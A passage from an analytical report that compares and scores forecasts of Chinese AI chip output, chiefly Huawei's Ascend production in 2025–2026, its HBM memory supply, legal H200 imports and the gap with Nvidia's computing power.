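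To cover all Chinese designers, IFP averaged the two figures and multiplied by 1.5, which gave 167,000 B300e. It chose 1.5 because Bernstein had estimated that the other designers produced half as much as Huawei in 2025. This method counts some memory twice, because all of CXMT's stacks already go into Ascends in the SemiAnalysis forecast and the other designers would need memory from another source.

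McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, took a different approach in December 2025. McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, wanted to show that Huawei could not catch Nvidia even on generous assumptions, so he chose chip counts instead of modelling factories:

- In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and 2 million 950s in 2027.
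- In the high case, it makes twice as many in both years.

If a 910C counts as 0.8 H100e and a 950 as 0.5, the median case gives 650,000 H100e in 2026 and the high case gives 1.3 million. The high case starts from 800,000 chips in 2025, close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues had already forecast, though McGuire called it double the highest public estimates. McGuire attributes a 2025 figure of 200,000–300,000 to SemiAnalysis, but this looks like its forecast for 2026.

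### Adding up every source of memory

Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support and added them up. The total is easy to rebuild:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e each | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Korean HBM from the old stockpile | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
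| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 879,000 |

The 950PR figure is a target. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 in 2026, with full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. SMIC could probably supply the logic dies. Allowing for a 20% packaging loss, the target would require 1.9 million dies, or only about 23,000 wafers at 83 good dies each. Still, a target is more likely to prove too high than too low. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is weak confirmation because the report also reflects Huawei's own expectation.

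Revenue provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware also reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips this year, or $8,000 a chip if it sells 1.5 million. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other 1.2 million chips, which seems low. Huawei may have made its revenue forecast before it raised prices, or Epoch AI may have counted too many 950DTs. CXMT's late start probably kept the number of accelerators with Chinese HBM below 100,000, which fits the second explanation.

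With 650,000 950PRs, 350,000 910Cs and 150,000 950DTs, the same calculation gives 680,000 H100e. A reasonable central estimate for Huawei in 2026 is therefore about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 1 million.

### Why the totals disagree

Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e is about 232,000 B300e, which is above the top of Grunewald's interval. Removing one kind of chip at a time explains the gap:

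| Epoch AI's chips for 2026 | H100e | B300e |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 880,000 | 232,000 |
| Without the 950PR | 505,000 | 133,000 |
| Without the 950PR or the 910C | 160,000 | 42,000 |
| Only 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 32,000 |

The 950PR alone accounts for the excess. Grunewald assumes that every chip needs HBM, so his estimate cannot include 750,000 accelerators that don't need it. Subtracting the 910Cs as well brings Epoch AI's figure very close to his median.

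The two forecasts agree about Chinese HBM but disagree about what else belongs in the total. An estimate of how much computing power Huawei will deliver should count all the chips, but an estimate of what China could sustain without foreign memory should leave out the 910Cs and the smuggled memory and keep the 950PRs. On Epoch AI's figures, the second total is about 495,000 H100e. Neither Grunewald's median nor Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM measures this total, because both leave out the 950PR.

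### Bank forecasts

Morgan Stanley is more optimistic about future output than any of these forecasters. It expects 800,000 accelerators to use Chinese HBM3E in 2027. If those are fewer than a fifth of China's total, China will ship more than 4 million accelerators that year. McGuire used 4 million Ascends as a deliberately extreme case for 2027.

The bank's number covers every Chinese designer and probably includes many small chips. If it is right, more than 3 million chips would use other memory or foreign HBM. That is physically possible. 3.2 million chips with 128 GB of ordinary memory each would need about 410 million GB, which would take at most 30,000 of CXMT's roughly 350,000 wafers a month. At the 950's die size, 4 million chips would take about 10,000 logic wafers a month. But customers may not want so many chips with slow memory, and CXMT may not sell the memory for them cheaply.

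The Straits Times reports another Morgan Stanley estimate, that the market for AI computing power in China could reach 646 billion yuan (roughly $90 billion) by 2030, more than seven times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. But the estimate measures spending, which can rise with prices even if chip output does not. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

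The table gives the forecasts in H100e, converted using 3.8 H100e per B300e and the chip ratings above. The conversions cover only Huawei unless the table names other designers.

| Forecast | Year | What it counts | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Grunewald | 2026 | Domestic production | — | 150,000 (95,000–760,000) |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
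| IFP | 2026 | Two borrowed forecasts | — | 235,000–610,000 |
| IFP | 2026 | All Chinese designers | — | 635,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | Assumed output | 1 million | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All memory sources | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | Assumed output | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | Assumed output | 2 million | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | Assumed output | 4 million | 2 million |
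| Morgan Stanley | 2027 | All Chinese designers | Over 4 million | About 2 million, if they match the 950 |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Chinese HBM only | — | Just under 1 million |

### How many independent forecasts are there?

The table's twelve rows draw on far fewer independent sources. SemiAnalysis supplied the memory figures behind its own forecast, the bottom of IFP's range and Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT, all three are wrong in the same direction. Grunewald's 60,000 advanced wafers a month is also the figure Patel and colleagues gave for SMIC in 2026.

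Most of the rest comes from Huawei. Its leaked plans were the source for Bloomberg's report, which set the top of IFP's range, and its production target is the largest item in Epoch AI's total. McGuire's median case follows the upper end of what others had published. He argued to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025 that Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 for 2026 supported the Commerce Department's 200,000 for 2025, because a doubling between the two years implied about 300,000 for 2025. But Bloomberg's figure covered only the 910C, while the department's covered all of Huawei's AI chips.

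Repeating a forecast can make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300e in 2026. He was quoting IFP's range from eight months earlier, which came from two forecasts published in September 2025. The 950PR went on sale after those forecasts were published, three months before he testified.

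A forecaster should treat all this as roughly two pieces of evidence, a model of China's memory supply and a set of company plans. The model probably underestimates chip output because it leaves out other memory, and the plans probably overestimate it.

### Designers other than Huawei

Estimates of the other Chinese designers' output vary even more in relative terms. The host of ChinaTalk rounded it down to zero. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power at about 80%, which implies that the others make about a quarter as much as Huawei. Bernstein estimated that they make half as much as Huawei.

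The last two shares are closer than they look, because Bernstein also had a lower figure for Huawei. Half of Bernstein's roughly 390,000 H100e for 2025 is 195,000, and a quarter of You and colleagues' 530,000 is about 130,000. Applying Epoch AI's share to its 2026 total gives 220,000 H100e.

Of these companies, only Cambricon has a public target detailed enough to check. McGuire rates its Siyuan 590 at 80% of Nvidia's A100, or about 0.25 H100e, so selling 300,000 of them would deliver about 76,000 H100e. He puts this at 12% of Huawei's output, but he compares Cambricon's 2026 target with the high case for Huawei in 2025. The same 76,000 H100e would be 9% of Epoch AI's total for 2026.

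If the 80% share is right, that leaves roughly 140,000 H100e for Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads and Cambricon's smaller chips. A fair guess for the 2026 output of all designers other than Huawei is 200,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 80,000 to 400,000.

Cambricon and other chipmakers compete with Huawei for the same inputs, so a forecaster can't simply add their targets to Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. If CXMT supplies 4 million stacks for chips finished in 2027, Huawei's 70% would be enough for about 490,000 of its 96 GB 950DTs after packaging losses. The remaining 1.2 million stacks would be enough for only 210,000 chips of the same kind from all other companies.

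Alibaba may have an advantage in getting memory from CXMT. Wang and colleagues report that it owns nearly 4% of CXMT and is its main cloud customer. But they expect only Huawei, Cambricon and some start-ups to use CXMT's HBM, and think Chinese designers would choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Smaller designers' output may therefore depend more on smuggling than Huawei's does.

Competition for logic wafers is milder. If Huawei's own factories start working, as Patel and colleagues expected, SMIC's production lines would be free for Cambricon. That would increase total Chinese output only if Cambricon could also get memory.

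### Compared with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and each is about a seventh as powerful, so its total computing power is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Within Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

Nvidia's output is uncertain too. IFP assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips, measured by computing power, would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which implies output of 4.34 million B300e, or about 16.5 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be 5.3% of that. IFP puts Nvidia's share of the American industry at 63%, with Google, Amazon and AMD making most of the rest. Dividing Epoch AI's Nvidia figure by that share gives about 36 million H100e for all American designers. Chinese designers' combined 1.1 million H100e would be about 3% of that total.

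China remains far from parity under all of these choices. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. In the ChinaTalk interview, he estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia, which would take 11 million wafers a year at a 30% die yield and a 75% packaging yield. TSMC makes about 17 million wafers of all kinds a year. At the end of 2026, China's advanced lines could be starting wafers at a rate of about half a million a year.

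The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in rated speed. Epoch AI breaks both gaps down for chips with Chinese HBM only:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | 71× | 32× |

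The totals are the products of the rows above them, allowing for rounding. By 2028 most of the memory gap has closed, but Nvidia's chips do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. The 2028 column is sensitive to the memory of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI uses 256 GB, but the reports it cites range from 192 GB to 1 TB. If each chip had more memory, Nvidia's HBM supply would be enough for fewer chips, and its lead in computing power would shrink.

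### The outlook to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The comparable figure for 2026 is 120,000, so Epoch AI is forecasting roughly eightfold growth in two years. The 2026 total of 880,000 H100e also includes chips with foreign memory and the 950PR.

Some of this forecast's inputs can be inferred from one of its scenarios. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic memory supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. This implies a domestic supply of about 270 million GB, enough for some 930,000 Ascend 960DTs with 288 GB each. Each 960DT should equal about 1 H100e, which gives roughly the forecast's total.

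If the memory came in 24 GB stacks, Huawei alone would need about 11 million, and CXMT would have to make nearly 15 million to supply all its customers. The CXMT figure is above the earlier central guess of 12 million but well inside the interval of 4 to 25 million. If CXMT made 12 million stacks, Huawei's total would be about 750,000 H100e.

Slower memory could raise the total. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap of more chips like the 950PR, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR for 2027 without specifying its memory. If it uses ordinary memory and reaches about 2 H100e, 500,000 of them in 2028 would add 1 million H100e and double the forecast. They would need more silicon than the same number of 950s, so logic supply could begin to limit output again.

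Epoch AI made a rough calculation for 2030 from deliberately optimistic assumptions. It supposes that at the end of that year China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

More memory explains only part of the growth between 2028 and 2030. HBM wafers would increase about 5.5-fold, and each gigabyte would support about three times as much computing power. The second increase follows from Epoch AI's assumptions that Huawei's speed per chip keeps doubling and that the Ascend 980 has 384 GB, though Huawei has not published specifications for that chip. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would reduce the range to about 8–13 million H100e.

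The calculation also assumes that SMIC can supply the logic. An Ascend 980 at eight times the speed of a 950 would need about 13 dies of the 950's size, even on the denser N+4 process, unless Huawei improved the design. Making 15 million H100e would take roughly 50,000 wafers a month before packaging losses, more than the 40,000 estimated for all of China's 7 nm-class lines at the end of 2026. SMIC might have that capacity by 2030, but memory would no longer be the only limit. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures through 2028 become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out before memory. That caution applies even more strongly to 2030.

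## How past forecasts turned out

People have been predicting China's chip output for over a decade, and many of their forecasts can now be scored, though it is too early to score forecasts for 2028. Each score below is an error factor, which is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the outcome scores 2.

The outcomes are often as uncertain as the forecasts. Huawei has never published a count of its Ascends, so forecasts have to be checked against later estimates, which still disagree about 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists 200,000 910Bs from the Financial Times, roughly 400,000 from 36Kr and 450,000 from both Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues put all Ascends for that year at 507,000. Because these estimates differ by up to 2.5-fold, a forecaster who scores 1.2 may not be any better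 than one who scores 1.5.

Cambricon is an exception because it is a listed company. In its annual report, it reported producing 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025, up 409.84%, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. Independent estimates had put 2024 shipments of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000–26,000. An error of 4% or less is impressive, but those analysts could work from Cambricon's published revenue, and nobody has revenue figures for Ascend chips.

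### Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest prominent forecast came from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, who told Congress on 12 June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The highest was 1 million, from Nvidia's 2025 report to the government. The Wire China found that this report contained no new modelling and drew on outside research, including work by SemiAnalysis and Bernstein. Nvidia's number was nevertheless higher than those firms' known estimates of 805,000 and 700,000 respectively.

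Other forecasts fell in between. In May 2025 the bank Mizuho expected Huawei to sell more than 700,000 Ascend 910 series units, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910 series*. In July, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 and warned that actual production might be lower.

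Bloomberg's September story, reprinted by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, put 2025 output at about 300,000 910Cs and up to 1 million dies. The 910Cs would use 600,000 of those dies, leaving enough for up to 400,000 single-die 910Bs, or up to 700,000 chips in total. Quoting only the 300,000 figure makes Bloomberg's forecast look much lower than it was.

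The table compares each forecast with Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000.

| Forecaster | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | 4.0, too low |
| Reported Huawei target, via Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | 400,000 | 2.0, too low |
| Mizuho, via Wccftech | May 2025 | Over 700,000 | 1.1, too low |
| Bernstein, via Epoch AI | 2025 | 700,000 | 1.1, too low |
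| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 700,000 (calculated) | 1.1, too low |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | 1 million | 1.25, too high |

The near-perfect score for Patel and colleagues is mostly circular, because Epoch AI's later estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's own figure for the 910C. If the outcome were 700,000, Patel and colleagues would score 1.15, Nvidia 1.4 and Kessler 3.5. Only Kessler's error is large whichever published estimate is used.

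Even forecasters who agree on the number of chips can differ by 40% on their total computing power if they assume a different split between chip models. Epoch AI estimates about 600,000 910Cs for 2025, twice Bloomberg's figure. With 300,000 910Cs and 400,000 910Bs, Huawei's computing power would have been about 380,000 H100e instead of 530,000.

### What Kessler may have counted

Kessler's forecast might still have been right if he meant only Ascends with logic dies made in China. The 800,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate contain 1.4 million dies, so Huawei would have needed about 1.75 million to allow for packaging losses. It should still have had more than 2 million TSMC dies stockpiled after 2024's production, enough to make every Ascend of 2025 without SMIC. The number with Chinese logic dies might therefore have been 200,000 or lower.

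On SemiAnalysis's figures the defence fails, because SMIC alone would have made enough dies in 2025 for several times as many Ascends as Kessler's figure allows. The published account of the hearing also has Kessler talking about what Huawei could make, with no mention of where the dies came from. (The Wire China attributes the number to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and applies it to all of China's advanced chips, which would make it even harder to defend.)

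The Bloomberg story suggests another explanation. Huawei had told customers earlier in 2025 that it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and it was keeping another 100,000 or so for its own cloud business and perhaps some state projects. Commerce may have picked up the sales figure, which leaves out Huawei's own use and all the 910Bs. The match could also be a coincidence, since 200,000 is a round number and was the Financial Times's figure for 910Bs in 2024. Kessler's claim was false as stated, but that doesn't prove the department had badly misjudged SMIC.

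### SMIC and the 7 nm barrier

The October 2022 export rule aimed to stop China from making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below. Many people took this as a prediction that China couldn't make them, although few gave a date and a number that could be scored. The prediction was already wrong, since TechInsights had found SMIC's 7 nm-class mining chip by July 2022. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro confirmed the error in August 2023.

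Some sceptics then argued that the phone's processor could not be a real commercial product because only 10% of the dies worked. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called this nonsense, and Huawei's later sales show they were right. At that yield, a wafer would give about 45 of the 140 mm² phone chips, so the 100 million Kirin products Huawei says it has shipped since 2023 would have needed around 59,000 wafers a month. That is more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity on most estimates. Even if half of those products used older chips, a 10% yield would be hard to believe.

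Their article also made several forecasts of its own, in September 2023:

| Claim | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and SMIC will have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 | The Kirin 9030, on N+3, in late 2025 | Date right |
| A 5 nm process with over 130 million transistors per mm² is possible | N+3 has about 113 million | 1.15, too high so far |
| Large AI chips on that process will follow soon after | Ascend 950, early 2026 | Right |
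| Chinese firms will make A100-class chips on SMIC's 7 nm process in volume within two years | Ascends with SMIC dies in 2025, and about 110,000 Siyuan 590s | Right for Huawei, nearly right for Cambricon |
| SMIC can easily reach 30,000 wafers a month in its first 7 nm factory, soon after mid-2024 | Under 20,000 for all of China in February 2026 (Nikkei) | At least 1.5, too high |

The capacity score depends on which estimate of the outcome one accepts. The forecast in the last row would count as a success under SemiAnalysis's own later estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but the earlier check against SMIC's known customers supports Nikkei's number.

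The 2023 article forecast technology more accurately than volume. It calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could yield over 10 million dies a year the size of the one in Nvidia's H100. The arithmetic is right, but the article treated wafers as the main limit. It noted that no rule yet covered equipment for HBM or advanced packaging. The United States restricted HBM in December 2024, and memory became the bottleneck. The article had made its 5 nm forecast conditional on unchanged restrictions, but it had not attached that condition to its volume claims.

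Reports that predicted earlier 5 nm production were less accurate. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC and Huawei expected to make 5 nm phone processors as early as that year. Huawei's phones of late 2024 still used N+2, so the forecast was about a year too early. Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei was expected to launch an Ascend 920 in the second half of 2025. The next new Ascend chip was the 950PR, which arrived in early 2026.

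Chinese toolmakers have missed their expected dates by more. In 2020 Chinese media expected Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's best-known lithography company, to deliver a machine for 28 nm chips by about the end of 2021. By 2023 the expected date had slipped to the end of that year. In the autumn of 2026 the Korean specialist Ahn Jin-ho had still not heard of a Chinese DUV machine in mass production. The expected wait of about a year and a half has become at least six years, so the forecast was off by a factor of 4 or more. Chipmakers may be testing such machines, and Bloomberg's sources credited SMEE with major progress in 2025, but machines on trial don't add much to output.

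### Self-sufficiency targets

The best-known numbers in Chinese chip policy come from Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015. It set targets for China to supply 40% of its core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Analysts have usually applied these targets to chips, though the plan did not set them for chips alone.

IC Insights, an American market-research firm that is now part of TechInsights, measured the share each year. It found that factories in China made 15.9% by value of the chips the country bought in 2020, so the 40% target was 2.5 times the actual share. The 15.9% includes chips from foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's. Chinese companies alone supplied about 6%, and the target was nearly seven times that.

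IC Insights also made forecasts, mostly by extending the recent trend. In 2019 it forecast that the share would reach 20.5% in 2023. TechInsights later estimated the 2023 share at about 23%, or about 1.1 times the forecast. In 2021 IC Insights forecast 19.4% for 2025. That was probably also too low, since the share had already passed that level, but it was much closer than the 70% target.

A government may set a target it doesn't expect to reach in order to direct money and effort. Forecasters should treat the goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month as a sign of where the government wants to go. Based on how past targets turned out, dividing it by something like 2 or 3 seems reasonable unless there is independent evidence of progress.

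The share measures sales value, so it can rise when prices do. CXMT's revenue boom in 2026 should raise the share sharply, even though the company's wafer capacity has grown much more slowly than its revenue.

### Legal imports in 2026

Early in 2026, before any of Nvidia's H200s had reached China, Erich Grunewald forecast that the country would acquire 320,000 B300e of computing power during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to be legally imported H200s, which is 192,000 B300e, or roughly 730,000 chips.

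The American side of the deal went largely as he expected. Washington began approving sales in January and cleared ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then held up the chips. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments only in late August. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

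Nvidia's sales put a rough ceiling on how many licensed chips reached China. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $25,000 each, close to Epoch AI's average price for that generation, that comes to 96,000 chips, or 25,000 B300e. On that estimate, Grunewald's figure for legal imports was too high by a factor of nearly 8. If only five companies received chips, at 10,000 each, it was too high by a factor of about 15.

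The two Reuters stories are hard to reconcile. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia recorded. Perhaps Nvidia or its partners still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the sources overstated how many there are. If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips amount to 158,000 B300e, 82% of what Grunewald expected China to import. He would then have been nearly right about the supply, but he wrongly expected Beijing to let the chips in.

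The refusal was foreseeable. Beijing had already blocked or discouraged the use of Nvidia's chips in 2025 on security grounds. When Washington moved to allow the H200, I-Connect007 reported that TrendForce expected strong demand but said sales depended on both governments. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes the Chinese argument that buying imported chips would leave China dependent on a supply Washington could cut off again at will. A forecaster could have treated Beijing's refusal as a separate outcome with its own probability, as with a planned factory that may never open.

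Nobody seems to have forecast Chinese orders for a weaker substitute, either. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. It is unclear how many Nvidia will deliver or how useful they will be for large models.

The mistake about H200s also led to errors in market share forecasts. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's 2026 market for high-end AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. By August 2026, it had raised that projection to nearly 90%, according to its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). Much of that increase could have happened without any rise in Chinese chip output,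 because the market shrinks when imports don't arrive.

### The predicted fall in Huawei's output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. 2026 is not over, but if the earlier estimate of 1.15 million chips and 700,000 H100e for the year is right, their forecast was about four times too low in chips and three times too low in computing power.

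Forecasters made errors in both directions. They were too optimistic about Chinese HBM, which is probably in fewer than 100,000 of the accelerators finished this year. Total output still grew because Huawei found other memory, including the slower kind that forecasters had ruled out as unsuitable for leading language models.

Huawei's own plan for 2026 was close to the estimated total but had the wrong mix of chips. According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, which together use exactly the 1.6 million dies Bloomberg reported. At 0.8 H100e per 910C and 1.6 per new chip, the plan comes to 640,000 H100e, within 10% of the estimate for 2026. But Huawei will probably make 350,000–430,000 910Cs, the four-die chip has not appeared, and the plan left out the 950PR, which is now the largest product by volume.

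Errors can cancel between categories as well. Grunewald expected domestic chips to supply about a quarter of his total, roughly 300,000 H100e, which is less than half of the 700,000 estimated for Huawei alone. The other Chinese designers probably add 200,000. Converting both figures to B300e, adding 25,000 for legal imports, and assuming that smuggling and other routes supplied the 48,000 he expected gives a total of about 310,000. This is close to his forecast of 320,000, so scoring only the total would hide his error on domestic chips.

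### The size and direction of the errors

Four forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output were made in 2025 or early 2026 and do not simply combine the others. The table compares each with the central estimate of 700,000 H100e and with both ends of its 90% interval.

| Forecast | H100e | Factor if the outcome is 700,000 | If 400,000 | If 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 220,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
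| Huawei's plan, via Gulf News, September 2025 | 640,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 650,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Grunewald's figure for domestic production, early 2026 | 300,000 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Typical factor (geometric mean) | | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A typical error for a forecast of the next year's output is therefore a factor of about 1.7, and perhaps 2.5. The six forecasts of 2025 output in the earlier table have a typical error only slightly smaller, a factor of about 1.6, even though most were made when the year was already half over. This excludes Patel and colleagues because that comparison is circular.

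These samples are tiny, and the four forecasts for 2026 share some inputs, so they provide less evidence than four independent forecasts would. The two large errors also came from the same assumption in both models, that every Ascend chip needs HBM. A forecaster who counts all kinds of memory should do better than either model, but may miss something else.

The direction of the errors depends on what people were forecasting:

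- Forecasts of Ascend output have mostly been too low, particularly those that relied on a single bottleneck.
- Forecasts of when SMIC would reach a new process were roughly right or a year too early, while the process itself turned out somewhat less dense than promised.
- Official targets and promised machines have been too optimistic by factors of 2.5 or more.
- The largest error concerned legal imports, which two governments could stop at any time.

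The forecasters' interests explain some of this. Kessler, whose department runs the export controls, gave the lowest number for 2025, and Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell to China, gave the highest. Gregory Allen, an expert on export controls who supports them, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers. Yet Nvidia's forecast for 2025 was much closer than Kessler's. Nvidia's longer-range forecasts look weaker, since it expected SMIC to be making several million 910Bs by 2027 and Epoch AI's mix for 2026 contains none.

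SemiAnalysis overestimated SMIC's capacity in 2023 and underestimated Huawei's output in 2025. It was arguing for stricter controls both times, first because it thought the existing ones had failed and later because it thought the HBM rule was working, so its interests alone don't explain why the errors went in opposite directions.

Too few forecasts state intervals to test them properly. Grunewald's interval for domestic production, 25,000 to 200,000 B300e, only just contains the central estimate of 184,000 for Huawei, and adding other designers' chips would put the total above the interval. His interval for total acquisitions probably holds. Epoch AI gives intervals for past output, most of which it says run about 1.5-fold in each direction. Its 2025 range for Huawei is narrower than that, at 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, and proportionally narrower than its 2024 range of 130,000 to 240,000.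 Epoch AI acknowledges that analysts disagree more about 2025 than about 2024, so the 2025 range looks overconfident.

Forecasting platforms could provide better evidence, because they fix the wording and deadline of each question in advance and score everyone who answers. Metaculus and CSET Foretell, which later became INFER, have hosted questions about semiconductors. Neither seems to have published scores for Chinese chip questions as a group, so there is no track record to compare with the analysts'. A question about total Ascend output would be almost impossible to settle, but one about Cambricon's would be easy because the company's next annual report should show how close it came to its target. It reportedly aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, compared with about 110,000 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

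## From chips to frontier training runs

China could make a million AI chips in a year and still be unable to train a frontier model on them. Companies use most of their chips to serve users, many of the newest Ascend chips lack fast memory, and many firms share the supply. A large training run also needs all its chips to work together for months, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from one another.

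### Where the chips go

Shen (2026) explains in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that AI companies use chips at three stages. Pretraining, in which a model learns basic patterns from a huge amount of data, takes the most computing power. Post-training is lighter and teaches the model to follow instructions. Inference means running the finished model for users. Chinese chips already do a lot of inference, but as of June 2026 Shen knew of no top Chinese model pretrained on them.

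A rough calculation for 2026 starts from the earlier mix of 650,000 950PRs, 350,000 910Cs and 150,000 950DTs, or about 680,000 H100e:

1. Leaving out the 950PRs because of their slow memory gives 355,000 H100e.
2. If companies use 23% of these for training, the share in the demand estimate below, that leaves about 82,000.
3. If the largest buyer gets a quarter of those, it has about 20,000 H100e, or 25,000 910Cs.

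The result could be too low, because companies can move inference to the 950PRs and keep the better chips for training. They also still have chips from earlier years. But inference demand is growing fast, and software limits how much of the rated speed users get. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, only partly matches the features of the Nvidia version.

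### Counting chips

In the first half of 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Its writers worked separately, one counting chips and the other counting uses for them, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up four sources:

| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
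| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Legal imports are the best-documented source, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies. The largest item is about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100e. This figure understates their value for inference, because the H20 has fast memory.

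Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Most of the Huawei Ascend chips in this total contain foreign parts. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second, with 470,000 chips equivalent to about 70,000 H100e.

The total excluding rented computing power is about 1.8 million H100e. An official figure, which a reader of Zakaria's article found in a government speech, gives some support for this. It put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so this would be 1.6 million H100e, or only 0.8 million if the officials counted 8-bit operations.

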